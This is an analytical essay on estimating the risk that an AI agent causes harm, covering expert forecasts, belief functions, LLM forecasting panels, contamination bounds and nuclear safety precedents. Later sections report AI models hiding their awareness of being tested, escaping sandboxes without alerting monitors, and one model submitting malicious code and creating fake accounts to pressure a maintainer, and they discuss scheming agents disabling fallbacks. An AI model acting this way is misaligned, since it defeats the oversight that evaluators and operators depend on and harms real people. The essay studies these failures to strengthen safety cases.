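The average treats each adviser as equally likely to be right, so the higher figure dominates. Logarithmic pooling gives the same result whether the advisers update on shared evidence before or after the company pools their answers. But it gives too much weight, for a safety case, to anyone who is confident that nothing will go wrong. If the first adviser had said one in a billion, the pooled figure would have dropped to about 0.002%, whatever the second adviser's reasons for saying 25%. The credal set has the opposite weakness, because a single pessimist can block approval.

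### What the forecasters were forecasting

The figures of 0.1% and 25% come from a 2023 exercise. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The researchers defined existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps either the population below one million or annual world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

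The 250-fold gap between the two groups' medians shows how much informed people can disagree, but it probably exaggerates the usual disagreement because the researchers chose participants who disagreed. Answers also varied within each group, from one in a billion to 3% among the sceptics and from 4% to 65% among the concerned. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the medians had moved only to 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the concerned.

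Part of the gap between the two groups came from how the question was defined. When it asked whether AI would cause the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were 1% and 32%. When it covered the next thousand years and a wider range of severe harms, they were 30% and 40%. The groups disagree much more about the timing of severe harm than about whether it might happen.

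Later surveys asked about less severe outcomes. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2023 exercise, asked its panel about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. For the institute's dashboard, the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), four language models research similar questions on the web every week. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the models' median forecasts from September. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk and used a much lower threshold for catastrophe, which the University of Queensland (2026) describes.

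| Forecasters | What counts as a catastrophe | Median or panel forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group, 2023 | Extinction or a million-year collapse | 0.1% by 2100 |
| Concerned group, 2023 | The same | 25% by 2100 |
| Institute's expert panel, 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100 |
| Four language models, 2026 | At least 10% of people die | 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050, 12.3% by 2100 |
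| 272 experts, 2026 | More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights | At least 10% within five years, for 18 of the 24 risks |

The 272 experts' higher percentages don't necessarily mean that they were far more worried than the institute's panel. A single cyberattack that cost $100 billion would meet the 272 experts' definition, and the institute's own experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in one event by 2050.

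The panel's figures also depend heavily on how fast AI improves. The median expert puts the chance of the larger catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

The four language models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, a much narrower spread than in the 2023 exercise. This agreement is weak evidence, because the models were trained on much of the same text and can access the same published forecasts.

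A credal set built only from experts' best guesses would be too narrow, because it would leave out each expert's own uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that this uncertainty accounted for about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts. Disagreement between experts accounted for the rest.

### Splitting evidence from ignorance

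Lohn proposes asking experts for more than a probability. Each expert's view becomes a triplet of numbers that add up to 1:

[*C*, *N*, *I*]

*C* is the strength of the evidence that a catastrophe will happen, *N* is the strength of the evidence that it will not, and *I* is ignorance. Belief is *C*, and Plausibility is *C* + *I*, which is everything the evidence against a catastrophe does not rule out. For the half-hidden die, the triplet [*C*, *N*, *I*] is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

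The idea comes from reasoning about witnesses. If a witness who is reliable 80% of the time accuses someone, the accusation supports guilt to degree 0.8. The remaining 0.2 counts as ignorance, not as support for innocence, because an unreliable witness may still be right.

To convert a triplet into a probability, Lohn ignores *I* and uses *C*/(*C* + *N*). Many triplets therefore give the same probability, and groups with very different probabilities can have the same Belief:

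| Group | Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.0005 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |
| Concerned | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.0005 | 0.9985 | 0.25 |

On these figures, the groups agree completely about the case for expecting catastrophe, but disagree about the case against it and about how much anyone knows. If the figures were accurate, further argument about how an AI system might kill everyone would be a waste of time, and the groups should instead discuss why the sceptics feel safe.

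Lohn presents this as a mathematical possibility and doubts that it describes the two real groups. The concerned participants were swayed by cases of more intelligent species driving others to extinction, which is evidence for catastrophe. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, which is evidence against it. The two groups' Beliefs therefore probably differed too.

The result also depends on the conversion formula, which assumes that the missing evidence would split in the same proportions as the existing evidence. Dividing the ignorance equally instead, as *C* + *I*/2, would turn the same triplets into probabilities of about 25% and 50%, reducing the 250-fold gap to a twofold one. The formula is least trustworthy when ignorance is high, which is the case the triplets are meant to handle.

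The practical proposal is more modest and seems worth adopting. Policymakers would keep asking for probabilities, but would also ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. The company's advisers could answer the same two questions about its tests. An adviser who says 25% after finding unfamiliar tasks in the live logs has told the company something very different from one who says 25% because nobody has checked them.

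### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert is 15% confident in a catastrophe and another is 20% confident. If both are certain about the rest, so that the remaining 85% and 80% count as evidence against, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The analyst multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other:

- Both support catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- Both oppose it: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
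- They conflict: (0.15 × 0.8) + (0.85 × 0.2) = 0.29

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the remaining masses by 1 − 0.29. This gives [0.042, 0.958, 0], so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.042. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32.

The answer changes again if the analyst interprets the experts' words differently. The analyst might treat the remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance, or consider each expert only 30% reliable and move 70% of each triplet to ignorance.

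| Reading of the two experts | Dempster's rule | Yager's rule |
|---|---|---|
| The rest is evidence against | 0.042 | 0.03 to 0.32 |
| The rest is ignorance | 0.32 to 1 | 0.32 to 1 |
| The rest is evidence against, but each expert is 30% reliable | 0.078 to 0.58 | 0.076 to 0.59 |

Dempster's rule combines expert estimates of 15% and 20% into a figure of 4.2%, lower than either. It treats the experts as independent sources who have each found good evidence against catastrophe, and two such findings are stronger than one. Bayes' rule gives the same answer if the starting probability is ½. But two AI experts have usually read the same papers, and then Dempster's rule counts the same evidence twice. Logarithmic pooling, which Lohn recommends for experts who interpret shared evidence differently, gives about 17%. This method is nearly always more suitable for forecasts of AI catastrophe.

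Lohn admits that no rule is always best and that the rules can give "strange and varied outcomes", which is an important shortcoming. In one paradoxical case, one engineer is 99% sure that a database fault caused an outage, another is 99% sure that a network fault did, and each assigns the remaining 1% to the agent being the cause. Dempster's rule gives certainty that the agent was to blame, because that is the only explanation both engineers allow. Yager's rule assigns almost all of the belief to ignorance, which is much more sensible.

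Lohn also cites a more basic problem raised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of the theory: Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper bounds on a probability. In the second row of the table, for example, one expert's triplet allows any probability from 15% upwards, and the other's allows any from 20% upwards. A true probability of 25% fits both, yet the combined Belief is 32%. A company that used combined Beliefs as lower probabilities in gamma-maximin could therefore rule out the true probability. Pearl does grant that the theory offers "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered", and the triplets are best suited to that use.

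### Language models as a panel of experts

In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts give estimates separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons, and then revise their estimates. A Delphi study usually takes three or four months. Jackson and colleagues write that few people understand both AI development and the field where the harm would occur.

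Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They assigned the copies 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or regulatory analyst, and used a setting that made the replies more varied. Each copy estimated the probability of an event. If the standard deviation of the estimates was 10 percentage points or more, the copies saw a summary and estimated again, for up to five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to copies that changed their estimates less between rounds. This weighting is questionable because a Delphi study is meant to have experts respond to each other's reasons, and the weighting favours copies that do not.

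The researchers tested the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all of which had appeared after the model's training data ended and had since been resolved. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than those of the site's human forecasters and had a better calibration score, even though the humans could use more recent news. The copies tended to be wrong more often when they disagreed more, but the evidence for this was borderline (*p* = 0.053).

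They then applied the method to eight defeaters in a cyber safety case. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the worry that developers have reasons not to shut a system down. It gave 19% to the eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning. The results were reproducible, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points across ten runs, but copies of one model share its blind spots and would repeat the same mistake just as consistently. The narrow range for seven different worries also suggests that the panel could hardly distinguish between them.

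*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) gave newer models a harder test, in which panels of five predicted how often various AI agents succeed at three sets of cybersecurity tasks, without seeing the true result. For the two strongest models, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and tasks, the predictions became little better than noise, so the earlier predictions had relied on information about the agents.

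The same experiment tested imprecise judgements, which did much worse. Each panelist gave a range of plausible values, and across the benchmarks those ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time. A company that used these ranges as a credal set would often exclude the true value.

### Evidence of calibration

Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen, is very hard to check for rare harms. By the rule of thumb for tests with no failures, a forecaster would need about 3,000 independent forecasts of 0.1%, none of which came true, to show with 95% confidence that such events happen less than once in 1,000 times. Nobody has a record like that for AI catastrophes.

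The available evidence comes from easier questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark in July 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, expresses more doubt about such comparisons because most of them used questions whose answers were already known. Even a clear win would be weak evidence of accuracy on questions about 2100, since most research on forecasting skill concerns events less than two years away, as Rosenberg and colleagues point out.

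Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2022, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and AI experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. Most forecasters expected AI to match such a team only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute reported that tests in 2025 showed it already had.

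These misses concern capabilities, and people can misjudge the pace of AI progress without misjudging its dangers. Still, the institute's experts put the risk by 2100 five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. If they have underestimated the pace, their overall figure of 5% is probably too low by their own reasoning.

There is even less evidence about imprecise judgements. Someone who always answers "between 0 and 100%" is never wrong, so a fair test has to penalise wide ranges as well as wrong ones. No study appears to have tested Belief and Plausibility in this way for AI risk. Lohn accepts that they may be less accurate than probabilities, which analysts have more practice using, and defends them mainly as a way to communicate.

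The company is in a better position than forecasters of human extinction because it can check its advisers' estimates against its own records. Suppose those records show, for each of 20 earlier agents, whether the test results held up in live work. If the 25% adviser is right about agents of this kind, the results should have failed to hold up for about five of the 20, and the chance of no failures is only 0.3%. If the 0.1% adviser is right, the chance of even one failure is only 2%.

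## Possibilities that nobody has listed

Advisers can only estimate the chance of events they have thought of, and every calculation so far has the same limit. Suppose the company has overlooked one way for its agent to cause an outage. All 50 replicas share a security certificate, a file that customers' software checks to confirm it has reached the right service. In 5 of every 10,000 live tasks, the agent replaces the current certificate with an expired one while tidying up old files, which stops customers' software from connecting. This never happened in the 10,000 tests because the test system used no certificates.

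### Where each method leaves it out

The company's fault tree had two branches, destructive commands and floods of requests, and gave a rate of 0.7 outages per 10,000 tasks. The true rate is about 5.7. Leaving out a branch has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, and varying the figures on the other branches will not reveal the mistake.

The credal set example allowed only a good agent, with 0.5 failures per 10,000 tasks, and a poor one, with 3. No mixture of the two can give a rate as high as 5.7. Updating changes the weights within each distribution but never adds a possibility that all of them exclude, so the clean tests narrowed the range without bringing it closer to the truth. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this gap because its priors can cover every failure rate from 0 to 1, but it leaves out the possibility that the tests and the live work have different failure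 rates.

Suppose the company uses info-gap analysis and lets its estimates for both branches of the fault tree be wrong by the same proportion. The total stays within the limit for errors up to about 43%. Allowing for larger errors covers more frequent destructive commands and floods, but it never adds a cause that the tree omits, such as an expired certificate.

The worst-case bound of 2% relied on permissions that confine the agent to one replica. If the certificate is stored elsewhere and the permissions do not protect it, the agent can take down all 50 replicas. Still, unlike a list, the bound covers actions that nobody has imagined, provided they affect only one replica. The company can therefore concentrate its search for omissions on ways the agent could affect more than one.

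### When the analysis itself may be wrong

A missing branch is one of many ways for a risk analysis to be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very small risks the chance of such a mistake can matter more than the risk that the analysis reports. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The probability that a decision maker needs is

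P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument solid and gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the reader's estimate, a thousand times the reported risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to justify believing that a risk is that low.

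Ord and colleagues divide flaws into errors of calculation, model and theory. A Mars spacecraft was lost in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction that produced most of the energy. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, at a time when nobody knew that radioactivity heats it. The missing reaction and the radioactive heating were unknown unknowns in the strict sense, and the people who missed them were among the best in their fields.

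Ord and colleagues' main case is the safety of particle colliders. An influential analysis put the risk that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State would create a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, far higher than the estimated risk. The argument did contain a mistake, which was to treat the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe its destruction. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed. Their corrected estimate was still below one in a trillion, so a flaw in a safety argument does not necessarily mean that the machine is dangerous. P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, may be very small,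 and Ord and colleagues concede that it is the hardest term to estimate.

One objection is that extra doubt could lower the probability as easily as raise it. "Probing the Improbable" replies that when the reported figure is extremely low, almost any other figure is higher. It accepts a second objection, that the doubt can never be removed, but argues that a second, independent argument reduces it. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider gave three arguments about black holes. The first was that they would evaporate. The second was that any that did not evaporate would be unable to lose their electric charge, as a dangerous one must. The third was that if both of these arguments failed, white dwarfs and neutron stars would not have survived as long as they have.

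They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even a reader who is 90% sure that the paper is wrong should raise the report's estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million. This seems right. The argument matters for the agent too, even though a limit of 1 in 10,000 is much higher than the risks they discuss, because few people would be 99.99% sure of any argument about an AI system.

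### Adding an unrestricted distribution

The company can build this doubt into its calculation. Let ε be the chance that live work lies outside what the tests represent, and P the distribution that the company would otherwise use. The new credal set contains every mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ

where Q can be any distribution at all. Statisticians call this ε-contamination. It combines a single distribution, with weight 1 − ε, and a worst case over everything, with weight ε. The worst Q is one under which the agent is certain to fail, so

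upper probability of failure = (1 − ε) × P(failure) + ε

Suppose ε is 1 in 1,000 and P gives 0.5 failures per 10,000 tasks, the expected rate under the Jeffreys prior. The upper bound, per 10,000 tasks, is

0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 10,000 ≈ 10.5

The bound is about 1 in 1,000, ten times the company's limit. Even if the tests had shown that the agent never fails on the work they represent, the bound would still be about ten times the limit, so more clean tests could not bring it low enough. The agent passes only if ε is below about 1 in 20,000.

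This is the earlier conservative bound with 99.9% confidence in the claim and a failure rate of 1 if the claim is wrong. Bishop and colleagues imagine an assessor who justifies this harsh assumption by saying "1 is the only upper bound I can trust". If the company could show that the agent would fail on at most 1 task in 100 even in circumstances nobody has described, the bound would drop to 0.6 and the agent would pass. But test results cannot support that claim, because the tests cover only circumstances that someone has described.

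The other methods can include the same doubt. An info-gap analysis could give 1 in 20,000 as the largest ε at which the decision is still acceptable. For the worst-case bound, ε is the chance that the boundary fails in a way that nobody checked.

### Where a figure for the doubt could come from

Ord and colleagues used retractions to estimate how often scientific papers contain serious errors. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. Under a statistical model, the retraction rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Hospital staff, who have good reason to be careful, get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of drug administrations. By these standards, 1 in 1,000 is an optimistic estimate of the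 chance that a long argument about an AI agent contains a serious error.

The record of safety claims is closer to what the company needs. Bishop and colleagues cite Fukushima and the Boeing 737 MAX as examples of how badly an approved claim can be wrong. The owner of the Fukushima plant designed its defences for a tsunami of about 6 metres, but the one in March 2011 was about 14 metres high and flooded the backup generators. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a fault in the 737 MAX's flight software within seconds. Two crews could not, and 346 people died in the crashes in 2018 and 2019.

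Yet somebody had thought of both possibilities. Engineers working for the plant's owner calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres, and a Boeing engineer asked in 2015 whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, the kind of failure that set off both crashes. An estimate of ε should cover possibilities that somebody raised but the safety case ignores, as well as those that nobody imagined, because both do as much damage.

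Nuclear power also allows a rough numerical check. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, so the estimate implied about 0.7 such accidents. There had been three: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, where three reactors melted down. If the estimate had been right for every reactor, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 4%. But the study examined two American designs, and Chernobyl's was very different. Excluding Chernobyl leaves two accidents, and the chance of two or more was about 16%, so the remaining record is only weak evidence that the estimate was too low.

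Bishop and colleagues think that carefully argued claims are usually not very dangerously wrong. That is plausible, but by the rule of thumb for tests with no failures, supporting a figure of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 safety cases that all held up, and frontier AI has far fewer. The company therefore has to estimate ε by judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends such judgements by comparing AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials to support their warnings. Rough expert estimates are unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options.

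### Good–Turing estimates

Statistics offers one way of estimating the unseen from the seen. Alan Turing devised it during wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a sample of *n* observations includes *N*₁ kinds that occurred exactly once, then

P(the next observation is of a new kind) ≈ *N*₁/*n*

Suppose the company sorts its 10,000 test tasks into kinds, such as resizing a database or restoring a backup, and finds ten kinds that occurred only once. Each of those ten tasks would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 9,999. The estimated chance that the next task is of a new kind is therefore 10/10,000, or 1 in 1,000. If the company assumes nothing about how the agent handles new kinds of task, it can use this estimate as ε.

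The formula requires the next task to come from the same source as the sample. Here that source is the test set, so the estimate applies to the next test, not the next live task. The company would do better to sample live tasks at random and count how many are of kinds the tests did not include. Even that count is valid only while customers keep asking for the same mix of work.

The estimate also depends on how finely the company divides the tasks. It is 100% if every task counts as its own kind, but may be close to zero if "changing a database" is a single kind. The company could also apply the formula to kinds of failure. But if it has seen no failures, *N*₁ is zero, so the estimated chance of a new kind of failure is also zero, which is clearly too low.

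The method would also have missed the expired certificate, because tidying up files is a familiar kind of task and the danger came from a part of the live system that was missing from the tests. A high Good–Turing estimate is a useful warning, but a low one is poor evidence that nothing is missing.

### Open-ended use and sudden changes

Jackson and colleagues argue that engineers can specify the possible failures in advance for nuclear power and aerospace, but not for frontier AI, which has general abilities and works in open-ended settings. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes the difficulty of drawing a boundary around such a system and then stating its operational design domain, the conditions under which engineers claim it is safe. Those conditions might include a maximum load for a lift, but for an agent that takes instructions in ordinary language,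 they include whatever its users think of asking.

Tests can miss rare problems even of a familiar kind, as Joshua Clymer points out in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*. An agent with a fault that appears on 1 task in 50,000 has about an 82% chance of completing 10,000 tests without showing it. Over a million live tasks, the fault would appear about 20 times.

Abilities can also change abruptly between models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, measures the difficulty of the mathematics problems that models can solve without writing out their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take about 40. A safety case that relied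 on reading an agent's written reasoning, and on this ability growing slowly, could have become out of date with one release.

### Agents that suspect a test

An AI agent may also recognise that it is in a test. In 96% of runs of one test behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation. If an agent behaves differently when it suspects a test, its test results provide little evidence of how it will behave in live work.

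If the company's agent suspected a test equally often, only about 400 of its 10,000 tests would show how it behaves without that suspicion. By the rule of thumb for clean tests, 400 tests give 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 75 in 10,000. The company would need 250,000 tests to collect 10,000 that the agent didn't suspect, and those 10,000 might be unusual in other ways.

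This is the most pessimistic reading, because a model can consider the possibility of a test and behave exactly as it otherwise would. There is little evidence on whether models do this. Anthropic's audits look for signs inside the model that awareness of a test shaped one of its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the audits found such signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much, which a reader of the safety case needs to know.

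Models do not always disclose when they suspect they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Anthropic's Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple classifiers trained on an older open model's internal activity could separate test prompts from real ones and correctly classified existing safety tests as tests. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, expects more capable models to hide their awareness better.

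Clean test results cannot rule out an agent that behaves well only when it suspects a test, and they even make such an agent slightly more probable. Suppose the company assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to an agent that always recognises tests and never fails them. That agent is certain to pass all 10,000 tests, while a good agent that averages 0.5 failures per 10,000 tasks has about a 61% chance of passing them all. The clean record therefore raises the probability of the test-recognising agent to about 1.6 in 1,000.

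A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) repeated the exercise in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

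They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible because an agent that wrongly concludes it is in a test could do the same in live work. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better in the follow-up work, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the evaluation explains the improvement.

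### Looking for omissions from outside

The company can reduce ε by asking other people to find what it has missed. Barrett and colleagues recommend "safety-case red-teamers" from outside the developer, whose explicit goal is to find defeaters, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. Using a different method can also help. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applied three techniques from systems safety to an AI coding agent working inside a frontier developer, and identified hazardous scenarios that current AI frameworks do not address.

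Two independent teams can also help the company estimate roughly how many defeaters remain unfound. Suppose one team finds 20 defeaters and another finds 15, of which 10 are the same. The second team found half of the first team's defeaters, so it probably found about half of all of them, which implies about 30 in total. The two teams have found 25 between them, leaving about 5. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate fish populations from the number of marked fish they catch again. The estimate is too low if some defeaters are hard for anyone to find, which is the case that matters most here.

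Outside reviewers need access that developers control. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although Anthropic removed nothing. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get to test new models from either company, though AISI did later test Mythos 5.2 before release. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose placing independent evaluators inside the developer to test its safety claims, and they have announced a first pilot with OpenAI. Reviewers who can inspect the live system are much more likely to notice an unprotected certificate than reviewers who see only a report.

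### Staged deployment

How much a company learns from a cautious start depends on what it assumes about the unlisted problem. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the tests do not apply, and that if they don't, the agent fails at some constant but unknown rate. If the agent fails on every live task, the company finds out on the first one. After seven live tasks without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate falls from 10.5 per 10,000 tasks to just under the limit of 1.

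But the problem might arrive later, with a software update or when the agent first gets an opportunity to do something harmful. A truly unrestricted distribution includes agents that succeed on any number of tasks and fail on the next, so live experience can never lower the bound. Staged deployment protects well against faults that appear at a steady rate. For other faults, the company has to limit how much damage the agent can do at each stage, and return to an early stage after any major change.

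### Monitoring

Monitoring can catch a failure that nobody predicted if the failure looks abnormal and someone can act in time. Monitoring is becoming less reliable for AI agents. AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes (isolated environments that restrict what an agent can reach) while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions.

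Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. For the company, a check on whether customers can still connect is probably more dependable than a monitor that tries to infer the agent's intentions. The connection check would detect the expired certificate even if nobody had thought of certificates.

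### Margins and reversibility

A safety case can also allow for mistakes in advance. One of the four main claims in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) is that the system works in a setting that can tolerate some errors. The company could make this true by adding a fallback that restores the previous state of the whole service, including its certificates, before a failure becomes an outage. The table shows how often the fallback would have to work in circumstances that the tests do not represent. It does not count any benefit from the fallback in ordinary work.

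| Chance that the tests do not apply (ε) | Upper bound without a fallback, per 10,000 tasks | Success rate the fallback needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 | none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.5 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 99.5% |
| 3 in 100 | 300 | 99.8% |

The last row is relevant to scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety* suggests that even quite favourable evidence might leave about a 3% probability of scheming, and that evidence this favourable is itself unlikely. The bound of 300 is extreme, since a scheming agent would not fail on every task, but the agent might well try to disable the fallback.

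A 95% success rate is much easier to establish than an ε of 1 in 20,000. Engineers can break a copy of the service in many ways and check that the restore works, without knowing which failure the agent will cause. The fallback must not share the agent's permissions or rely on the same certificate. It also helps only if the harm is reversible. *Open questions in physical AI safety* argues that sandboxes, dry runs and rollbacks lose their guarantees once a model controls a physical machine. The company can restore a deleted database from a backup, but it can't undo the injury if a robot drops something on a person.

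## How engineering and public policy use these methods

Nuclear regulators required backups and safety margins long before anyone could estimate how often a plant would need them. Most established safety regimes now combine such requirements with probabilities, because a worst-case bound does not show how likely events outside the set it covers are, and very low probabilities are too hard to verify for regulators to rely on them alone.

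### Design-basis accidents

The first American reviews of reactor safety relied on distance. In the late 1940s, a committee under the physicist Edward Teller proposed an empty zone around every reactor, with a radius in miles of 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts. A 250-megawatt reactor needed a radius of 5 miles, and a modern one that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat would need about 17. According to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), some zones at Hanford, a huge plutonium site in Washington State, extended beyond the site's borders. The formula was a worst-case bound that assumed almost no knowledge of reactors, and it soon proved unworkable.

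Regulators turned instead to design-basis accidents, a list of "credible" events that a plant must withstand. The list includes a major break in the cooling system, the ejection of a control rod and the loss of outside power. Designers could ignore a meteor strike, which was considered possible but not credible. This approach is also a worst-case set bound, but deciding which events are credible requires a rough judgement of probability.

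Regulators had counted on the containment building to hold in the radioactivity after any accident, but in 1966 experts reviewing two large new plants realised that a melted core might break through it. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) quotes the laboratory director Alvin Weinberg, who recalled that the industry then had to argue that a severe accident was possible but extremely improbable. The 2% bound on the agent's damage has the same weakness as the containment argument, because it is valid only if the agent's permissions hold.

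Early estimates of the risk of reactor failure were poor. The manufacturer General Electric put the odds of a reactor failing to shut down when needed at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Other experts put them between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, to produce better estimates of accident risk. About 60 people worked with fault trees and event trees for three years, at a cost of about $4 million. They could not estimate the risk by counting accidents, because American reactors of the relevant types had run for only about 200 reactor-years, without a core melt. By the rule of thumb for tests with no failures, that record shows only that melts happen less than about once in 67 reactor-years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated a rate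 300 times lower than that limit.

| Event | Estimated probability per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| Core melt | 1 in 20,000 |
| Accident that soon kills 10 or more people | 1 in 3 million |
| Accident that soon kills 100 or more | 1 in 10 million |
| Accident that soon kills 1,000 or more | 1 in 100 million |

Rasmussen's team thought its probabilities could be wrong by a factor of about 5 in either direction, which puts the chance of a core melt between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 4,000.

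The team acknowledged that it could not prove it had found every possible accident. Its best argument was that large amounts of radioactivity can escape only if the fuel melts. Any major accident must therefore involve melting fuel, whatever its original cause, so the analysts could work backwards from the known ways fuel can overheat.

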